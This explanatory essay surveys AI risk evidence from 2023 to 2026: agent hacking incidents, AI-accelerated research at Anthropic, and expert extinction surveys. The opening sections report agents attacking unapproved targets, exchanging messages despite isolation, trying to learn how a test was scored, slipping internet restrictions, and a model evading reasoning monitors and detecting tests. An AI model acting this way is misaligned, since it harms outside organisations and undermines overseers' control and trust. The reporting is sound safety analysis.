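The largest incident took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

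On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic reported a fourth in September. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

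The UK's AI Security Institute tested for the same behaviour in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters switched off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Next Web* published these results on 28 September. The institute could repeat the test many times because no real organisation was at risk, so its figures are better evidence of a tendency than any single break-in.

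These incidents resemble Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone more than any other story from 2023. In both, an AI system worked towards a score and treated the limits people had set as an obstacle. Marc Andreessen argued that software has no goals of its own, but these agents harmed an outside company while pursuing a task OpenAI had given them.

What the agents did falls far short of what Yudkowsky described. Their developers had asked them to hack something, and the agents went wrong by choosing targets nobody had approved. OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. In Yudkowsky's account, a system hides its intentions until people can no longer stop it, then kills everyone because it has other uses for the world. Nothing in the public findings suggests that the agents wanted to keep power over anything after the test, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

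OpenAI did not recognise its own agents as the attackers for a week, which is more worrying than the damage they did. Control over AI systems depends on people noticing when something is wrong, and this may be getting harder. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies use other programs to check that text for signs of trouble. In November OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model was better than its predecessor at evading such checks in some tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, who quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects the checks to lose most of their value soon, though he accepts that they can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

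### Does AI now speed up its own development?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that help build better machines. By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much their models did this. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the September estimate depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

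Neither figure measures speed. If a research project takes ten days, five of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes about 5.6 days, so research is only about 1.8 times as fast. The amount of code per Anthropic engineer grew about eightfold between 2024 and the spring of 2026, but a large share of that code may also go into products and internal tools that do not improve the next model.

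In a report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version was firmer than the private one. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was a speed-up of just below two times, but the company added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the figures in the private version.

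METR studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

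They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If both estimates are right, then without AI Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development, and it replaces Anthropic's more cautious statement from August. It also surprised some people who study the subject. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

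Outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

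Staff surveys add little evidence. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered these answers very weak evidence. If everyone at a company worked 12 times as fast, its models should have improved by much more than a factor of two.

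There are also other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress. METR itself pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. OpenAI's figures partly support his argument. By its own version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch had measured 14 points a year across the industry since late 2024. That is an acceleration of about 17%, far short of a doubling, even though OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily.

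### When would the loop sustain itself?

A doubling of pace, even one caused entirely by AI, is not a Singularity, because the pace may then level off, just as a factory that buys better tools may double its output once and stay there. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues ask the stricter question of whether AI could keep progress accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". An intelligence explosion requires such acceleration, but the acceleration would not necessarily lead to infinite intelligence or to anybody's death.

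Their model follows one improvement around the loop:

1. Researchers find a better training method, so a given amount of computing goes further.
2. The next model is more capable as a result.
3. The more capable model makes the researchers more productive.
4. The researchers look for the next improvement, which is harder to find because they have already used the easier ideas.

The loop sustains itself if the gain in step 3 is greater than the extra difficulty in step 4. Cunningham and colleagues quantify this with Epoch's index, on which a 1% improvement in methods adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. They assume that researchers must then work 1% more effectively to keep the same pace. AI can supply that whole 1% only if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that each point has raised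 it by about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. At that rate, AI supplies a gain of only about 0.6%, so progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and computers.

The paper describes this as a rough calculation and suggests that the figure has been rising. The calculation is also very sensitive to its inputs. It assumes that methods become three times as efficient every year, but the paper also cites a newer estimate of ten times. Using the newer estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself. If research effort has instead grown fivefold a year, the threshold rises to more than 22%. Such growth is possible, since OpenAI's use of computing for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. The paper is therefore more useful for showing what companies would have to measure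 than for settling whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

METR's later findings don't contradict the paper, because Anthropic kept adding people and computers while its pace doubled. METR saw no clear sign that a lack of ideas, computing or data would stop further progress within a year, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, and thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

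Klainerman quotes Sam Altman, who wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman replies that chemists can make many of the components of a living cell but have not got them to keep one another going, and he thinks AI systems that improve parts of their own machinery are in the same position. The comparison is a useful warning against counting components, but Klainerman asks for a system that needs no people at all. Cunningham's condition is easier to meet because it allows researchers to stay, as long as progress keeps accelerating without more of them.

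### What this means for Donoho's prediction

Donoho predicted in 2023 that automated research would bring only small gains, because computers would handle the tactics and people would still have to choose the strategy. He seems to have been right about the division of work. In November OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. A few who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. METR heard similar accounts at Anthropic, where AI mainly assists researchers and rarely makes a major contribution alone.

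He seems to have been wrong about the size of the gains. If METR's estimate is roughly right, help with tactics was enough for Anthropic to make nearly two years of progress in one year. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the typical answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but in October the company's median researcher actually used agents that would have cost an outside customer about $2,400 a day.

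Donoho's theory could have led him to expect this. He argued that a field moves faster when researchers can repeat and modify one another's experiments with less effort. An agent that sets up an experiment overnight reduces that effort further, so people can test many more of their ideas even if the agent doesn't generate any. In 2023 he pictured a program that works through variations of a finished study until none are left, and gave less thought to one that helps with every new study people design.

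His prediction could still come true later. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of research where success is easy to check and is then held back by the rest. Some of the easily checked parts have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. After a spurt, progress would again depend on people's ideas, unless AI had learned to choose a research direction by then. One of OpenAI's researchers thought he was still better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

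## What do expert surveys and forecasting tournaments say about extinction?

We can't yet observe whether AI will kill everyone, so people who argue about it often cite experts' estimates of the probability, which vary widely. In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the median answer has been 5% or 10% for extinction or something comparably bad. In a 2022 tournament, people with a strong record of forecasting world events put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. All these numbers are guesses, and some change a great deal when the question changes slightly.

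### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey that produced the misused "half of AI researchers" statistic. In October 2023 it ran a much larger one, inviting about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part.

Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question. All three again asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but they gave different causes or periods. Grace and colleagues report these results:

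| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the first row. A reporter could accurately quote either number.

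As in 2022, respondents gave higher answers to the question about losing control than to the broader one about AI advances. With the larger samples of 2023, chance alone would produce a difference in means this big in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably raised the answers.

Nearly all respondents also answered a question from the earlier surveys about the probability of five long-run outcomes. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The AI doom stories of 2023 cannot have created this view, because AI researchers already held it years earlier. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while extinction was becoming front-page news.

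Wording mattered far more when the survey asked about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI Impacts asked other respondents the same about every *occupation*, and the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

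*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the gap look less strange than it is because it describes the earlier milestone as machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much easier than doing every task better.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task had a combined forecast of 17 years away. For those who instead gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, it was 34 years away. AI Impacts averaged the two groups' forecasts to get the year 2047.

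On the Singularity, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. But the median chance of a hard takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task, was only 10%. The median rose to 60% when the period was thirty years.

### The survey repeated

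AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The summary page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents.

According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied. The forecast date for machines to outperform people moved forward to 2042 for every task and to 2098 for every occupation. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%.

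The doubling sounds more dramatic than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023, 47% of respondents had already given 10% or more. Once that share passes half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, even if only a few percent of respondents have changed their minds. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Portfolio also reports how many researchers thought particular scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Deepfakes and other false information came first, at 83%. Under half had that level of concern about a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. In a separate survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about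 deepfakes, which already exist.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see whether specialists and skilled forecasters would agree if they had to argue with each other. It published the results in July 2023. About half of the roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

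The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and could revise their forecasts.
3. The institute combined these into mixed teams, which argued again.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and members could revise once more.

Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due within a few years, and for persuasive explanations. No one could score a forecast about 2100, so on the distant questions participants also earned rewards for predicting what others would say.

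The final median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows, according to Grace and colleagues:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological specialists | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI specialists | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| Specialists in existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

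The intervals show how much each median might have differed if other people from the same group had taken part, not how uncertain the risk itself is. The AI specialists' interval is wide because few of them took part.

After four months, the median AI specialist still gave a probability of extinction from AI about eight times that of the median superforecaster. Both groups were paid to be persuasive and had read each other's best arguments, but few changed their minds much.

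In a later project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. For a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups' medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics seem to have doubted mainly that AI could become so dangerous so soon.

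The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, so its figures leave out the "disempowerment" that AI Impacts included. They also stop at 2100, while two of the three AI Impacts questions have no deadline. These differences explain some of the gap between the survey's 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, but not why specialists and superforecasters in the same tournament disagreed.

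### Who was better at predicting AI?

By 2025 many of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts. Across all subjects, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of just under 10%, and specialists about 25%.

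This is a reason to trust the specialists more on how fast AI improves, but a weaker reason to trust them on extinction, which also depends on what AI systems try to do and whether people can stop them. The institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimate of existential risk, so nobody can simply take the best forecasters' estimate as the right one.

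AI Impacts' respondents may also have been too cautious about progress. In 2023 they thought AI would need 22 years to reach an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra had solved every research-level problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath. Solving a problem that has already been posed is easier than producing a new theorem worth publishing, but the result still makes 22 years look much too long.

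The institute now questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI, and scores their forecasts as the answers become known. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did, though the earlier forecasts came from different people answering a different question. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

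In the spring of 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. Such a catastrophe could kill about 800 million people and leave more than seven billion alive, so it should be more likely than extinction. Insider.gr, a Greek site summarising a Bloomberg article, nevertheless described this work as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg concluded that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

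### Why the numbers are weak evidence

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. If it rained on forty, the forecaster knows to raise future estimates. Nobody can check extinction forecasts this way, because human extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to adjust the estimates. Superforecasters earn their records on questions that resolve within months or a few years and often have many precedents, so those records may be weak evidence of how well they can predict an unprecedented event decades away.

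AI researchers know more about the technology, but as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, building AI does not make someone good at forecasting. The researchers' answers are also so far apart that most of them must be badly wrong. Averaging can cancel errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but any error they all share remains in the average.

People also choose whether to take part. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean probability of 50.5% beforehand. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% on nearly the same question. The attendees had come because the subject interested them, but the surveys also differed in other ways, including more than two years of AI progress between them.

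AI Impacts did more than most pollsters to avoid over-representing worried researchers. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that figure did not come from committed worriers. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because people who think AI is likely to end in disaster may avoid careers in it. The later survey probably also included too few researchers at the leading AI companies, since these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to survey.

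The tournament's researchers found the largest effect of wording in a separate experiment on college graduates. They gave some participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These participants gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those who answered in the usual way. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

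AI Impacts replies that researchers are used to numbers, and that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The reply is reasonable, and nobody has shown that AI researchers would be as easily swayed as the graduates. But neither format has a record of producing accurate forecasts, so it is unclear which answers to believe.

The results are better evidence of what AI researchers think than of what will happen. They show fairly reliably that many researchers don't consider the chance of an extremely bad outcome negligible. It is unclear how much of the worry concerns extinction itself, because the main questions combine it with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts suspects extinction's share of the worry may be low, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

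### What three years of survival can show

The fact that people are still here does little to settle the disagreement. Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.4%, and each spreads the risk evenly over the 77 years. The first then expects a risk of about 0.065% a year and the second about 0.005%, so both think people will almost certainly survive the first few years.

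- The first forecaster expects a 0.195% chance of extinction in the first three years, so a 99.805% chance of survival.
- The second expects a 0.016% chance of extinction, so a 99.984% chance of survival.

Survival until 2026 was about 1.002 times as likely if the second forecaster was right (99.984% against 99.805%). Someone who found the two equally believable in 2023 should now favour the second by 50.04% to 49.96%.

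Even survival until 2100 would be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. The second gave it a probability of 99.6% and the first 95%, a ratio of 1.05, so someone who started out undecided would end the century only about 51% confident in the second. If the forecasters expect most of the danger to come later, after somebody builds a superhuman machine, three quiet years are even weaker evidence.

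Humanity's survival so far is stronger evidence against forecasts of extinction soon than against forecasts of extinction later. A forecaster who in 2023 gave a 90% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over that period, would have put the chance of it happening by now at 27%. Typical AI researchers and superforecasters made no such forecast. Evidence about how capable AI systems are, and whether people can control them, is much more useful for judging their estimates than the absence of a catastrophe.

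### From "a median of 5%" to "a 5% chance"

Reporters often presented a summary of opinions as a fact about the world. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, leaves out disempowerment and suggests that thousands of researchers had agreed on a number. In the 2023 survey, many gave a chance below 5% and almost half gave at least 10%. The article opens with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but when AI Impacts asked about losing control, the median answer was 10%.

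*TIME* reported the same results more carefully, writing that a majority of researchers saw "at least 5% chance" of extinction "or similarly severe outcomes". VentureBeat led with the forecast that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. Leading with the same survey's forecast of 2116 for the automation of every occupation would have given readers a much calmer story.

The confusion continued in 2026. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, then cites more than 270 experts who gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without further safeguards. The article explains that catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. A reader who remembers only the two percentages may think the experts agreed with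 Hinton.

### Can a weak estimate justify caution?

Hinton doesn't claim to have calculated his figure. He says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% is not unreasonable, and adds, "We should obviously be cautious."

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, gives two reasons to take such guesses seriously. First, the surveys disprove the common and reassuring assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because even a minister who decides not to regulate AI is relying on a view of how dangerous it is, usually without stating it. She thinks the numbers are better used as a reason for urgent research than as a basis for exact decisions.

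The argument does not depend on the higher estimates. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction corresponds to 400 million expected deaths and a 0.4% chance to 32 million. Even the lower figure is far more than governments accept from most technologies.

But a large enough imagined loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, however poor the evidence for it, so the precaution's drawbacks matter too. Inspecting new AI models may be worthwhile at either probability if it is inexpensive and would catch other dangers. A long halt to AI research would delay useful discoveries, so justifying it requires a better estimate of the risk, or better evidence that the halt would reduce it.

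AI researchers are divided in much the same way. In the December 2024 survey, 72% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. But when asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose slower, 34% chose faster, and 29% chose the current speed.
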